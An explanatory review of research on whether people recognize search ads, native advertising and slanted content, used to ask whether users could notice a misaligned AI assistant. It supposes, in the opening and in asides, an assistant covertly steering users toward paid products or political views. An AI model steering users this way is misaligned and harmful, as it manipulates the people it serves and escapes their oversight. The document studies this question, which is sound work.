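# Do people recognize sponsored or slanted content, and can users be relied on to notice a misaligned AI assistant?

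## What does it mean to recognize sponsored or slanted content, and how is it tested?

An AI assistant is a conversational system, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that people ask for help or advice. Someone who asks one to recommend a laptop or explain a tax rule normally expects the answer to serve their interests, but it might not. A company could pay to have its products favoured, a developer could tilt answers towards a political party, or training could leave the assistant with an aim that nobody chose. Some arguments about AI safety rely on the hope that users would notice. User oversight here means relying on users to notice, resist and report an assistant's misaligned behaviour, which is behaviour that serves some aim other than what its users and developers legitimately want from it.

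Experiments on whether chatbot users recognize sponsored or slanted content are only a few years old, but advertising and media researchers have studied similar questions for decades. Advertising researchers study sponsored content, which is material that someone paid to have shown or written, whether or not it is labeled. Native advertising is hard to recognize because it is made to look like the unpaid material around it, such as a bank's article about mobile banking set in a newspaper's own typeface. A disclosure is a label or statement that lets people learn that someone paid. Media researchers study slant, which is a consistent lean towards one side through the choice of facts, wording, emphasis or order. Slanted content need not contain false statements or be paid for. In both fields, recognition means correctly judging that an item is sponsored or slanted.

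Recognizing sponsored content is an imperfect parallel for noticing a misaligned assistant. Readers know that advertising exists and roughly what advertisers want, and many countries legally require a label. Steering by an assistant (pushing a user towards an option or opinion for a reason other than the user's interest) may have no label and no familiar motive. But a person may talk to the same assistant for months, which gives them more chances to spot a pattern than someone reading one article in an experiment.

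### From noticing to reporting

For user oversight to work, the user has to see a cue that something is off, understand what the cue means, infer a motive behind it, discount the message (give it less weight because of who is behind it or what they want), and then act on the suspicion or report it. A user can fail at any one of these steps while succeeding at the others.

Readers attend to disclosures selectively and often miss them (Amazeen and Wojdynski, 2018, *The effects of disclosure format on native advertising recognition and audience perceptions*). In Wojdynski and Evans's model of covert advertising, a reader can recognize an advertisement from the top down, by processing the disclosure, or from the bottom up, by weighing features of the message and its setting. An assistant that steers covertly gives no disclosure, so its user can recognize the steering only from the bottom up.

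People who notice a label may not understand it. Publishers mark paid articles with phrases such as "partner content", "in association with" and "brought to you by". Amazeen and Wojdynski cite several surveys and experiments in which people noticed the word "sponsored" but did not understand that it meant paid advertising.

People can recognize an attempt to influence them, discount it, and still be influenced. Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta, of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, studied flattery with an obvious ulterior motive. Participants saw the motive and discounted the compliments, but their initial favourable reaction persisted alongside the corrected one, according to the abstract in the American Marketing Association's *Even Phony Flattery Helps Close Deals*. The university's own summary, HKUST (2010), adds that customers came to view the flatterer more positively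 in the long term. So a user could sincerely say, "I know it's buttering me up," and still be influenced by the flattery.

Recognizing a persuasion attempt also doesn't always lead people to discount it. The meta-analysis *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021) covers more than 25 years of research. In most of it, people who used their knowledge of persuasion resisted more and judged marketers less favourably, but results varied considerably between studies. In *Beyond Skepticism*, Isaac and Grayson ran four studies showing that the same knowledge can make a seller more credible. This makes sense if some sales tactics are honest, because a shopper who knows how persuasion works also knows which tactics to trust.

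The last link has been studied the least. Amna Kirmani and Margaret Campbell, writing in *Social Psychology of Consumer Behavior*, knew of only one published paper on the strategies consumers use against marketing persuasion. It was their own, and it identified 15 strategies. Some, such as confrontation and punishment, make trouble for the seller, while others, such as withdrawing, protect one shopper without warning anyone else. This difference matters a good deal for user oversight, because a user who quietly stops asking an assistant about mortgages avoids the problem but doesn't report it to the developer.

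Losses along the chain multiply. If, hypothetically, 80% of the people who reach each of the five links get through it, only about a third (0.8⁵ ≈ 33%) complete the chain. A study of one link therefore gives at best an upper limit on how many people would complete it.

### Persuasion knowledge, and when people use it

Most of this research builds on the persuasion knowledge model, which Friestad and Wright (1994) set out in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*. Persuasion knowledge is what people know about how and why others try to persuade them. The model has two parties, an agent and the target the agent wants to persuade. The target draws on knowledge of the topic ("this camera is outdated"), of the agent ("car salespeople are pushy") and of persuasion itself. The agent draws on knowledge of the topic, of the target and of persuasion. Both have goals, and a target may knowingly accept a sales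 pitch to get something they want from the agent.

People acquire this knowledge largely by experience. In Kirmani and Campbell's account of the model, children tend to take actions at face value until about age 11, when they start to consider the motive behind them, and adults go on learning. A shopper who meets several salespeople in a row who all stress what they have in common with the customer may conclude that stressing similarity is a tactic. Friestad and Wright call that moment a change of meaning. From then on, the shopper hears the same friendly remark as a technique. It follows that people take time to recognize a new form of persuasion, and most have only a few years' experience with AI assistants.

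People don't always use the persuasion knowledge they have. Campbell and Kirmani (2000), in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, tested when they do, using a salesperson who flatters a customer. The motive for flattery is obvious before a purchase but less obvious afterward, when the sale has already been made. Some participants played the customer, and so had the purchase to think about, while others only observed. When the motive was obvious, both groups used their persuasion knowledge to judge the salesperson. When it was less obvious, the customers used it less than the observers did and found the salesperson more sincere.

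Campbell and Kirmani's explanation is that inferring a motive takes mental effort. A first impression ("she seems nice") forms more or less automatically, but correcting it ("she's on commission") takes spare mental capacity. Someone using an assistant to finish a report by five o'clock is like the busy customer, while a safety researcher reading the transcript afterwards is like the onlooker and may find it hard to believe that the user missed something that looks so obvious.

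Persuasion is also harder to deal with when the persuader is a helper. Kirmani and Campbell collected students' own descriptions of attempts to persuade them, some from a six-week diary study. Among the hardest to handle were encounters with mixed motives, such as those with a tutor who might also want to sell more lessons. The student could not be sure at any given moment whether the tutor was teaching or selling. People also tend to take longer to spot persuasion in noncommercial relationships, because they aren't expecting it. An AI assistant that gives good help nine times out of ten is much more like the tutor than like a car dealer.

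Some experiments suggest that people are too suspicious, whereas the findings so far suggest they are too trusting. In one study in *Consumer responses to flattery during sales transactions* (Main, 2004), participants read about flattery in a shop and responded more negatively than the situation warranted when the compliment came after the sale. In a field experiment, real shoppers reacted to whether they had been flattered, and it hardly mattered whether the compliment came before or after the purchase. UBC News described later work by Main, Peter Darke and Darren Dahl on flattery at a sunglasses kiosk in a student union building, with 102 students as the customers. They call this excessive suspicion the sinister attribution error.

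These findings are hard to compare because Campbell and Kirmani count onlookers' suspicion of after-sale flattery as a use of knowledge, whereas Main counts much the same suspicion, in customers, as a mistake. Both readings are defensible, since the shop assistant may be hoping for repeat business or may just like the sunglasses. The persuasion knowledge model doesn't resolve this. As Kirmani and Campbell state, it is neutral on whether a target's beliefs are accurate and covers only how those beliefs shape the response. Evidence that people became suspicious therefore doesn't show that they recognized anything. To test recognition, a researcher needs items whose true status is known and a way to find out what participants took them to be.

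### Ways of measuring recognition

The least intrusive way to ask is with an open question afterwards. Amazeen and Wojdynski showed 800 American adults a web page, then asked them to write down what they had been thinking while they looked at it. Questions about advertising came later, after an unrelated task, so that a participant who wrote "this is just an ad for a bank" would have produced the idea without help. Some people notice an advertisement but don't think it worth writing down, so open answers probably understate recognition.

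A direct question ("Was the article you read an advertisement?") catches those people, but it also puts the possibility into the participant's head. Campbell and Kirmani's experiments give a reason to take this seriously, because reminding busy customers of persuasion motives beforehand, in a way unconnected with the sale, made them use their persuasion knowledge more. Isaac and Grayson make a related criticism of their own field in *Priming Skepticism*, that researchers have often prompted persuasion knowledge with materials that dwell on distrust, and so may bias participants towards the sceptical side of what they know. Participants may also guess what the researcher wants. To avoid that, Boston University's *Content Confusion in an Era of Fake News* compared opinions of a publisher among people who had and had not recognized the advertising, rather than asking them outright how they felt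 about native advertising.

Instructions given before reading can have a similar effect. Amazeen (2021), in *Native advertising in a mobile era*, told some participants to read an article only for as long as it kept their interest, and told others to read carefully to the end because they would be asked about its format, topic, author and source. Those told to read carefully were more likely to recognize native advertising, though not by enough to offset the extra effort of reading on a phone. Experiments that ask for close attention are therefore likely to overstate how well people recognize sponsored or slanted content in everyday situations, such as chatting with an AI assistant, where nobody tells them to watch for sources.

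Researchers also have to find out what participants took to be the advertisement, because answering "yes, I saw advertising" may not mean they recognized the article as advertising. In the control versions of Amazeen and Wojdynski's page, an article under a reporter's byline had an ordinary display advertisement embedded in it, so a reader who reported advertising would have been right. In earlier work by Wojdynski, adding the sponsor's logo to a disclosure made people more likely to recognize the article as advertising, but also more likely to mistake the disclosure for a display advertisement.

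Asking participants to mark items avoids some of this. The researcher shows them a page of, for example, search results and has them mark every one they think is paid. Because the page mixes paid and unpaid items, the test records both paid items that participants miss and unpaid items they mark by mistake. The drawback is that the instructions make participants look for paid items throughout the task.

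Researchers can track eye movements and behaviour without asking participants any questions. The randomized experiments in *Native Advertising in Online News* combined all the main types of data: clicks, eye movements and survey answers. Combining them is useful because eye movements and clicks are ambiguous on their own. Eye tracking can show that someone looked at the word "sponsored", but not whether the word meant anything to them. A click is even more ambiguous, because one person may click on a native advertisement thinking it is news, while another knows it is an advertisement and wants the product.

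Self-rated skill is easy to collect, but it doesn't measure whether people recognize sponsored or slanted content. A widely used scale has people rate themselves on six statements, such as "I can see through sales gimmicks used to get consumers to buy." Kirmani and Campbell report that high and low scorers behave differently, so the scale measures some real difference between people. But it doesn't check their ratings against correct answers, and consumers tend to believe that they resist persuasion better than their peers do. Psychologists call this the illusion of invulnerability. People who learn about a tactic but assume it works only on others are less guarded against it. Similarly, when younger participants were more likely to say they had seen advertising, Amazeen and Wojdynski could not tell whether they had recognized native advertising or just reported more of it.

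Studies measure recognition in many different ways, so their percentages are hard to compare. Wojdynski, Evans and Hoy (2018), in *Measuring Sponsorship Transparency in the Age of Native Advertising*, found no established way to measure how clearly a message conveys that it is paid advertising, so they built a scale. When one study reports more recognition than another, the difference may come from the readers, the advertisement or the question asked.

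### Hit rate, false alarm rate and d′

When a researcher shows people a mix of paid and unpaid items, two numbers describe how well each person did. The hit rate is the share of sponsored or slanted items that the person correctly identifies. The false alarm rate is the share of unpaid or balanced items that the person wrongly calls sponsored or slanted. A hit rate alone is nearly meaningless, because anyone can reach 100% by calling everything an advertisement.

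Signal detection theory provides a way to combine the two. Imagine that every item gives a reader some impression of how much it resembles advertising. Unpaid articles produce impressions scattered in a bell curve around a low value, and advertisements produce a second bell curve, of the same width, around a higher one. The curves overlap. The reader sets a threshold somewhere and calls everything above it advertising. The distance between the two peaks, measured in standard deviations, is the sensitivity index, d′ (read "d-prime"):

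d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into the matching position on a standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is about 0.84 and z(10%) is about −1.28. A d′ of zero means the person cannot tell the two sorts of item apart.

Suppose a hypothetical Reader A labels 80% of advertisements as advertising, but also 60% of articles. The difference between the z-scores for those rates is 0.84 − 0.25, so A's d′ is about 0.59. Reader B labels only 50% of advertisements as advertising, but just 10% of articles, so B's d′ is 0 − (−1.28), or about 1.28. Reader A catches more advertisements, but Reader B is much better at telling them from articles. If B had A's false alarm rate of 60% and the same d′ as before, B would catch about 94% of advertisements. If A's false alarm rate fell to B's 10%, again with no change in d′, A would catch about 24%.

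The distinction matters in practice because a warning can make readers more willing to label content as sponsored or slanted without making them better at recognizing it. They then correctly label more of this content (hits), but also mislabel more ordinary content (false alarms), so counting only hits makes the warning look successful. Bertram Gawronski and colleagues make this argument about fake news research, using existing data to separate the ability to tell real stories from fake ones from a general tendency towards one answer. Schemer, Tulin and Hameleers (2026), in *Biased Judgment or Lack of Skill?*, likewise scored the two separately for true and false information about Russia's war against Ukraine.

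Many studies of sponsored content don't collect the data needed for the calculation. If an experiment shows each participant a single paid article, it yields only a hit rate for the group. Measuring false alarms requires other participants to see an unpaid version and answer the same question. For slant, someone must also decide which items count as balanced before false alarms can be scored.

Some published figures sound like hit rates but measure something else. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, a study of chatbots that promote products, ["detection accuracy"](S1) is the share of products participants identified as sponsored that actually were.

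A participant who correctly flagged one sponsored product and missed nine others would score 100% on the measure in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), even though their hit rate, the share of sponsored products they flagged, would be 10%.

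## Can people tell paid search results from unpaid ones?

When someone searches Google for "buy laptop", it ranks pages from its index and lists the best matches without charging anybody. It also sells places on the same page to advertisers, who bid on search terms and pay for each click. Paid and unpaid results look much alike, with a title, a short description and a web address in similar colours, so people have to rely mostly on labels and position to tell them apart.

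Google has a financial reason to keep the difference between paid and unpaid results subtle, because it earns money when someone clicks an ad, whether or not the person knew it was an ad. Lewandowski (2017) points out in *Users' Understanding of Search Engine Advertisements* that advertising brought in 88.9% of the $90 billion in revenue that Google's parent company made in 2016, and that roughly four-fifths of that advertising money came from search.

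Labels on paid search results have changed over the years, so each finding below applies to the labels in use at the time. In 2013 Google shaded its paid results and showed them above the unpaid list and in a column on the right. By 2016 it had replaced the shading with a new label and dropped the right-hand ads. A 2024 survey by Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, used a screenshot in which the paid links were labeled "sponsored".

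The best-known early figure comes from Fallows's 2005 report on American search users for the Pew Internet & American Life Project. Only 38% were aware that paid and unpaid results differ, according to *An Empirical Investigation on Search Engine Ad Disclosure* (Lewandowski, Kerkmann and colleagues, 2017). Fallows described searchers in the report's subtitle as "confident, satisfied and trusting" but also "unaware and naive". Even people who know that search ads exist can fail to recognize one when they see it.

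### The German study of 1,000 users

Lewandowski's group in Hamburg tested people on actual results pages. In December 2013, a market research firm ran the group's survey, marking task and selection experiment with a representative sample of 1,000 German internet users.

Of the participants, 90.8% rated their own Google search skills a 1 or a 2 on the German school scale, which runs from 1 (best) to 6. Most (81%) named advertising as a source of Google's revenue, although a quarter of those also named incorrect sources.

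Among respondents, 73.3% correctly said that a company can pay Google for a preferred listing. When these 733 people were then asked whether it is possible to tell paid from unpaid results on the page, 58% said yes.

Lewandowski combines the two answers and reports that 42% of users either don't know that companies can buy placement or don't know how to tell the ads apart. That figure is too low because it counts only the 308 of the 733 people asked the second question who answered "no" or "don't know". Adding the 267 who had already failed the first question gives 575 out of 1,000, or 57.5%. Even this number is somewhat uncertain, because people who say the results can't be distinguished may be criticizing Google's labels rather than admitting that they don't know how to tell the results apart.

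When the researchers asked how ads differ from other results, only 37 people named all three features that distinguished ads at the time (the shading or layout, the position at the top and the position on the right). Another 341 named some of them. But describing an ad from memory is harder than spotting one, so the marking task is a better test of recognition.

In that task, participants drew frames around areas on five screenshots of Google results pages. The first screenshot was pixelated, so only the layout could help. The other four were legible. On some pages people had to mark every ad, and on others every result for which nobody had paid Google. The scores from Lewandowski and colleagues were:

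| Results page | What to mark | Marked everything correctly | Made at least one wrong mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixelated page | Ads | 25.8% | 12.4% |
| Help with taxes | Ads | 35.0% | 18.0% |
| "Buy glasses" | Unpaid results | 19.0% | 27.6% |
| "Vivienne Westwood" | Ads | 15.8% | 31.9% |
| "Buy laptop" | Unpaid results | 7.6% | 29.4% |

Only 1.3% of participants marked all five pages perfectly. Another 9.6% made no wrong marks but missed some areas they should have marked.

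### How much the strict scoring matters

The 1.3% figure includes only people who found every ad on every page. Someone who missed a single ad was counted the same as someone who found none, so the figure doesn't show that almost nobody can recognize a search ad.

The score also can't be higher than 7.6%, the share of participants who correctly marked the laptop page, which was the hardest. That page had a box of products from Google Shopping in the middle of the unpaid results. Google didn't charge for those listings at the time, so participants had to mark the box as unpaid, and only 30.7% did. Those who left it out because it looked like advertising failed the page, but their suspicion was fairly reasonable, since Google later turned its Shopping results into ads.

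Some omissions may just be due to laziness, since framing every unpaid result on a full page is tedious and a participant in an online survey may well stop after the first few.

The wrong marks are harder to excuse. On the three pages where people had to mark ads, between 12% and 32% of participants raised at least one false alarm by marking an unpaid result. On the glasses and laptop pages, where they had to mark unpaid results, more than a quarter marked a paid one on each page, even though the instructions had just told them to think about who was paying. The study scores people by page rather than by result, so d′ can't be calculated from its figures. The figures are consistent with most users recognizing some ads and missing others, and with very few being reliable across several kinds of page.

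Layout seems to have helped people recognize paid results a good deal. More people got the pixelated page entirely right than any legible page except the one about taxes, although some pages were also more complicated than others. A recommendation in the middle of an AI assistant's paragraph has no right-hand column or shaded box to set it apart.

Self-rated skill did not predict performance. On the tax page, 33.5% of the people who had given themselves the top grade marked everything correctly, compared with 36.6% of those who had chosen the second grade and 33.3% of those who had chosen the third. Knowing that ads can be distinguished from other results was a better predictor. Of the participants who had said this was possible, 47.1% got the tax page fully right, compared with 25.1% of those who had said it wasn't. Still, more than half of the better group made a mistake or omission on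 this page, which was the easiest of the legible ones.

### Do people who miss ads choose them more often?

In *Are Ads on Google Search Engine Results Pages Labeled Clearly Enough?* (2017), Lewandowski, Sünkler and Kerkmann asked the same 1,000 people to imagine that they were entering a cooking competition and had searched for "calamari recipe", then to mark the results they would spontaneously click on. A randomly chosen half saw an ordinary list, while the other half saw the same list with yellow shading and an info button on the first two results, as if these were ads. Since all the results were actually unpaid, any difference between the two halves must come from the label or from chance.

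With the ad label, 40.3% of the people who had failed the marking task chose the first result, compared with 21.6% of those who had passed it. For the second result, the figures were 28.3% and 13.7%. Lewandowski and colleagues emphasize that people who can't recognize ads choose them about twice as often as people who can.

On the page without the label, 58.0% of those who had failed the marking task chose the first result. The label cut that share by about 18 percentage points, so at least some of them must have noticed it and given it weight. Among those who had passed, the share fell from 64.4% to 21.6%, a drop of about 43 points. As a group, those who failed evidently still responded to the label, but much less than those who passed.

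The results for the group that passed should be read with caution, partly because it had only 51 people on the page with ads and 45 on the page without. The group's heading in the results is "all areas labelled correctly", which can't be literally true of all 96 people because only about 76 got the laptop page fully right. The group may consist of the 9.6% who made no wrong marks but missed some areas, which would mean they were careful but not perfect. The researchers also couldn't assign skill at random, as they did the labels, so people who passed may differ from the others in ways that also affect what they choose.

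Here too, what people said they knew was a poor predictor of what they chose. On the page with ads, 38.5% of those who knew that companies can pay for placement chose the first result, compared with 42.9% of those who thought companies can't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Campbell and Kirmani found a similar gap between having knowledge and using it among busy customers.

### Ofcom's test in the UK

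Ofcom's surveys of British adults are more recent and use a simpler test. For its *Adults' Media Use and Attitudes Report* (2025), Ofcom showed search engine users a screenshot of a Google search for walking boots, in which the top four links were labelled "sponsored". About half (51%) correctly answered that these links were at the top only because someone had paid. Others thought they were the most popular results (25%) or the most relevant (24%).

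This test is easier than the German one in one important respect, because the question directs people to the four ads. They only have to know what "sponsored" means, which is the second step in the chain from noticing to reporting, and about half didn't show that they knew.

The scoring is strict in a different way, so the true share who understood that the search links were paid for is probably somewhat above 51%. In Ofcom's *Adult Online Knowledge and Understanding Survey 2024*, respondents could tick several statements about the links, and only those who ticked payment alone count towards the 51%. Someone who ticked both "paid" and "relevant" counts as wrong, though both can be true, since a shop that pays to appear under "walking boots" presumably sells them. When the same survey asked why a celebrity had praised a product in a post, 76% ticked payment but only 57% ticked payment alone,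 which gives an idea of how much the scoring can matter. Ofcom uses the lenient figure for the celebrity's post and the strict one for the search links, which makes people look better at recognizing paid praise than paid links.

The score has changed little, from 48% in 2018, when Ofcom first asked the question in this form, to 54% in 2023. Meanwhile, 82% of online adults said they were confident of recognizing advertising online. About four in ten search users were confident but gave the wrong answer.

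Older people did better, with 59% of over-65s answering correctly compared with 37% of people aged 16 to 24. Over half of the younger group were both confident and wrong, while the over-65s were less confident than average. These results fit poorly with the idea that people learn to recognize a persuasion tactic simply by encountering it often, because younger adults have had plenty of exposure to online advertising.

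One possible explanation is that older people are more suspicious and would call any link "paid". Ofcom's search test can't rule this out because it included no unpaid links that people could mistake for paid ones. But over-65s did worse than 16-to-24-year-olds at spotting a fake social media profile (73% against 86%), and general suspicion should have helped them there too.

The newest figures are similar. In autumn 2025 Ofcom surveyed 7,533 adults, and 81% were confident they could recognize advertising (*Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles*, 2026). *Media audiences are engaged, but selective and skeptical* (Price, 2026), a summary for the publishers' association Digital Content Next, reports that 52% correctly identified paid search results, both overall and among people aged 16 to 24. If the figure for the youngest group is right, that group improved by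 15 points in a year while the overall figure barely changed. Ofcom changed its survey method between the two years and treats the trends as indicative only, so the jump may not be real.

### Evidence from what people do

Sahni and Nair (2020), in *Sponsorship Disclosure and Consumer Deception*, tested whether people act as if ads deceive them, without asking them anything. They ran a randomized experiment on a mobile restaurant-search service, varying the format and labelling of paid listings for more than 200,000 users. They then tracked clicks and conversions (the steps towards a purchase that advertisers want).

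Researchers compared a typical ad with two extremes, one with no label and one with a prominent label (Stanford GSB, 2018). Suppose, hypothetically, that 8% of users choose a restaurant when its ad has no label and 5% when the label is prominent. If the typical label also gives 8%, users are behaving as if it weren't there, and the ad is getting business by passing as an ordinary listing. If the typical label gives 5%, users are behaving like people who know that the listing is an ad.

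Sahni and Nair found that the subtler ads were no more effective than the prominently labelled ones. Nair says in INFORMS's *Researchers Find that ‘Native Advertising’ Builds Credibility, Not Perceived as “Tricking” Visitors* that there was "little evidence" of users being tricked into clicking. The ads worked, but largely without clicks. People noticed the ad and might later search for the restaurant or visit its page. Sahni and Nair interpret the results to mean that users saw the ads as ads and used them to evaluate the advertiser.

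This evidence has some strengths that the marking task lacks. The users were real customers looking for somewhere to eat, there were a great many of them, and no researcher had prompted them to think about advertising.

Still, the two results are compatible, mainly because they measure different things. Orhun (2016), who discussed an earlier draft at a conference of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), quoted the FTC's policy on deception, under which the basic question is whether a practice is likely to affect the consumer's decision. Someone who mistook every ad on a page for an unpaid result would fail Lewandowski's test, but the FTC would have little to object to if that person picked the same restaurant they would have picked anyway.

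Search ads often give people something close to what they wanted. Lewandowski cites work by Jansen in which people rated ads and unpaid results as about equally relevant for shopping queries. In a related restaurant experiment, telling users that a listing was an ad made the restaurant more appealing, according to Stanford GSB (2016). But the ad label put people off in the calamari experiment, perhaps because people looking for a free recipe aren't interested in a company that is selling something.

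The reassuring result about restaurant ads carries over only partly to AI assistants. A restaurant that advertises wants diners to enjoy the meal, and the app's users could look at its page and compare it with others before deciding. An assistant that steers its user may have an aim that conflicts with the user's, and it may offer only one recommendation, with no alternatives to compare.

Average behaviour also doesn't reliably show whether users recognized an ad. If a label attracts some users and repels others, the two effects can cancel out, so a subtle ad and an obvious one do equally well overall even though the subtle one misleads people in both groups. And if knowing about the payment changes nobody's choice, users who knew behave the same as users who didn't. Sahni and Nair's experiment is therefore much better evidence that the ads did little harm than that any particular user recognized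 them.

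## Can readers tell a paid article from journalism?

A paid article is harder to recognize than a search ad because it appears where an ordinary article would, whereas search engines put their ads in fairly predictable places. In 2018, for example, the website of *The New York Times* carried "The Future of Energy", a piece about ExxonMobil's plans to make fuel from algae. The newspaper's in-house studio created it as part of a campaign for which ExxonMobil paid $5 million, according to Boston University's *Native Ads Are Shaping Climate Opinions*. The piece had the paper's usual format and font, and only a small banner at the top of the page named the sponsor.

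That banner, or label, is usually the main cue. A reader may also notice a sponsor's logo, a missing byline, or frequent mentions of one company. Amazeen and Wojdynski cite evidence that some publishers made their labels less prominent after advertisers complained that the ads were too easy to recognize. They also cite a count in which 92% of the most-visited online news sites ran native advertising in 2015–2016, so most people who read news online have probably come across it.

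### Experiments with one paid article

In the first of two experiments by Wojdynski and Evans (2016), 242 people saw an editorial story and a paid article that quoted an executive of a made-up company. The label on the paid article had one of four wordings ("advertising", "sponsored by", "brand voice" or "presented by") and one of three positions. Only 17 people (7%) identified the paid article as advertising, according to the University of Georgia's *Despite growth, native advertising is still difficult for consumers to recognize*.

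Readers were seven times as likely to recognize the article as paid when the label used "advertising" or "sponsored" as when it used a vaguer phrase. Only 17 people recognized it, so that ratio must come from roughly 15 people against 2, and the true advantage could be much smaller or larger. If the groups were equal in size, about 12% of those who saw the clearer wording recognized the article as paid.

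Wojdynski tested more features of the label on 343 people in *The Deceptiveness of sponsored news articles* (2016), using 24 versions that combined two wordings, two levels of prominence, three positions, and a logo or no logo. The European Journalism Observatory's *The Native Advertising Deception* (2018) reports that 67.9% of participants failed to identify the article as native advertising. Another 14.6% thought the label was itself a display ad, which left 17.5% who recognized the article as advertising.

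Prominence and the logo made a significant difference, but this time wording did not, possibly because even the vaguer of Wojdynski's two labels ("Partner Content by", followed by a name) identified the sponsor.

Amazeen and Wojdynski's later experiment used a representative sample of 800 American adults. The article, "America's Smartphone Obsession Extends to Online Banking", was a real ad for Bank of America, which the researchers placed on a page from Vox, *The New York Times* or *The Wall Street Journal*. Of the people who saw a labelled version, 9% recognized it as advertising. The figure varied with the label:

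| Feature of the label | Version | Recognized the article as advertising |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Partner content" | 3.4% |
| Wording | "Sponsored content" | 9.8% |
| Wording | "Paid advertisement from" the named sponsor | 12.0% |
| Prominence | Small, light grey text | 5.5% |
| Prominence | Large text in a red box | 11.0% |
| Sponsor's logo | Absent | 6.6% |
| Sponsor's logo | Present | 10.5% |

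The difference for the logo could be due to chance. Even with a large label in a red box, about nine in ten readers didn't recognize the article as advertising. Amazeen and Wojdynski's odds ratios imply that combining the best version of each feature would raise recognition only to a little under 20%.

Their experiment also provides a rough false alarm rate. About 62 participants saw a control version with the same text, a reporter's byline and no label, and two of them (3%) said the whole article was advertising. Together with the 9% hit rate, this gives a d′ of roughly 0.5, so readers had trouble telling advertising from journalism as well as being reluctant to call things advertising.

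The 3% false alarm rate is almost the same as the 3.4% hit rate for "partner content", which suggests that this label was nearly useless. The false alarms came from only two people, too few for a precise comparison, and both were right that the text was an ad. Still, of all these experiments, this is the closest to an assistant that steers without disclosure, because the readers had little except the text to go on, and hardly any of them became suspicious enough to say so.

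### Seeing the label without understanding it

Wojdynski and Evans used eye tracking in their second experiment to find out whether people miss the label or see it but still don't realize the article is paid. Only 40% of participants looked at a label at the top of the page, where most publishers put it, compared with 90% for one in the middle and 60% for one at the bottom. Participants were also more likely to recognize the article as paid when the label was in the middle, and visual attention helped to explain the effect of position.

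But only 17% of participants in this experiment recognized the article as advertising. If the three groups were of equal size, about 63% looked at the label, so at most 27% of those who looked recognized the article as advertising. Moving the label would therefore fix only part of the problem, since more people saw the label and still didn't recognize the advertising than didn't look at the label at all.

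Matthew Binford and colleagues found a similar gap with the labels that Facebook added to political ads in 2018 to show who had paid for them. The 120 participants looked at the label, but it didn't improve their understanding of who had paid. However, De Keyzer, Dens and De Pelsmacker, in *The processing of native advertising compared to banner advertising*, tracked the eyes of 90 people looking at Facebook and found that those who looked at an ad for longer were more likely to recognize it as an ad. They interpret this as an effect of attention, but people who already suspect that a post is an ad may also look at it longer to check.

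Part of the trouble is that "sponsored" is vague. Fortune (2014) reported a survey in which half of the respondents thought "sponsored content" meant that a sponsor had paid for and influenced the article. A fifth thought an editorial team had produced it and the sponsor had only funded it, 18% thought the sponsor had only paid to have its name next to it, and 13% thought the sponsor had written it.

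It's hard to blame readers for this, because publishers use such labels for different arrangements. Palau-Sampio and Iranzo-Cabrera (2026) define branded content as sponsored material that editorial teams create but brands finance and control. The ExxonMobil article came from the newspaper's own studio, while the banking article came from an outside content company, Brandpoint. Readers who know that somebody paid for an article may still not know who chose its words, which makes it harder to judge how far to trust it.

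### Judging many items at once

People did considerably better in Hyman and Franklyn's *Going Native* (2017), which used 16 native ads, 5 ordinary ads and 8 pieces of news or editorial content from several publications and platforms. Participants classified each item they saw as paid or unpaid, or said they didn't know. They correctly called native ads paid 37% of the time, called them unpaid 49% of the time and didn't know 14% of the time. They recognized even ordinary ads as paid only 81% of the time, so that is a fairer standard for native ads than 100%.

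How well participants could tell native ads from editorial items depends on both the 37% and the false alarm rate, which is how often they called an editorial item an ad. If the false alarm rate was 10%, d′ for native ads would be about 0.95; at 20% it would be 0.51, and at 37% it would be zero. Whatever the rate was, d′ was about 1.2 higher for ordinary ads, because participants judged both types of ad against the same editorial items. This large difference supports the view that the disguise works, rather than that people are reluctant to call anything an ad.

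Recognition was 37% here and between 7% and 18% in the experiments with one article, probably in large part because the researchers asked different questions. Amazeen and Wojdynski first asked whether there had been any advertising on the page, and 48% of all participants said yes. They then asked those people where it was and why they thought it was advertising, and few of them were referring to the article. If the researchers had asked only the first question, recognition would have appeared about five times as high.

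Their method may also have missed some people. As Amazeen and Wojdynski acknowledge, a participant who takes "advertising" to mean banners could answer no despite knowing that somebody had paid for the article. Hyman and Franklyn's participants couldn't make that mistake, because they had to give a verdict on each item. But the task also told them what to look for, and after a few obvious ads they had a good idea of what a paid item might look like. (The FTC's staff, in an experiment of their own, avoided asking outright whether an item was advertising.)

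The studies also used different labels. Hyman and Franklyn found that modest changes to labels raised recognition meaningfully, though it stayed well below the level for ordinary ads. Labels probably can't explain the whole gap, since recognition would have stayed under 20% even with the best label in Amazeen and Wojdynski's experiment. The studies differ in several ways at once, so we can't tell how much each difference contributes.

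The most favourable result comes from Switzerland, where Guido Keel's team at the Zurich University of Applied Sciences ran an online experiment with 1,800 people. Over a third couldn't distinguish paid articles from journalism, according to Swissinfo's *Study reports confusion about ‘journalistically-packaged advertising’*, so nearly two-thirds could. Depending on the platform and the label, up to 60% failed to notice that an article was sponsored. Even with the worst combination of platform and label, readers did better than the average in the American experiments, so the 9% figure doesn't apply to readers in general.

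People also do better when they get several chances. In an experiment with news home pages, published in the *Journal of Interactive Advertising* in 2019 and summarized by Dana Hackley, 32% of participants identified none of the seven native ads they saw. The other 68% caught at least one. That is much higher than the other results, but it would happen even if everybody had only a 15% probability of spotting each ad, since 0.85⁷ ≈ 0.32. Someone who uses an assistant every day gets far more than seven chances, which is a point in favour of user oversight. However, the arithmetic assumes that each chance is independent, and a person who doesn't know what to look for may miss the same cue every time.

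### Who recognizes paid articles, and what they think of them

In Amazeen and Wojdynski's experiment, younger and better-educated people were more likely to recognize a paid article. Each extra year of education multiplied the odds of recognition by 1.32, so four more years would roughly triple them. A reader 30 years older than an otherwise similar reader had about 40% of the younger reader's odds.

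This is the opposite of the age pattern in Ofcom's 2024 survey on paid search results. Amazeen and Wojdynski suggest that younger people have had more practice with online news, but practice alone can't explain both findings.

Specific knowledge seems to help readers recognize native ads. Wojdynski found that readers already familiar with native advertising were more likely to spot it. Amazeen and Bucy (2019) gave people ten multiple-choice questions about how news is made. According to the review *Determinants of individuals’ belief in fake news*, those with higher scores were more likely to recognize a native ad and to mentally argue against it. The questions tested what people knew, unlike the self-ratings that failed to predict who could mark search ads correctly.

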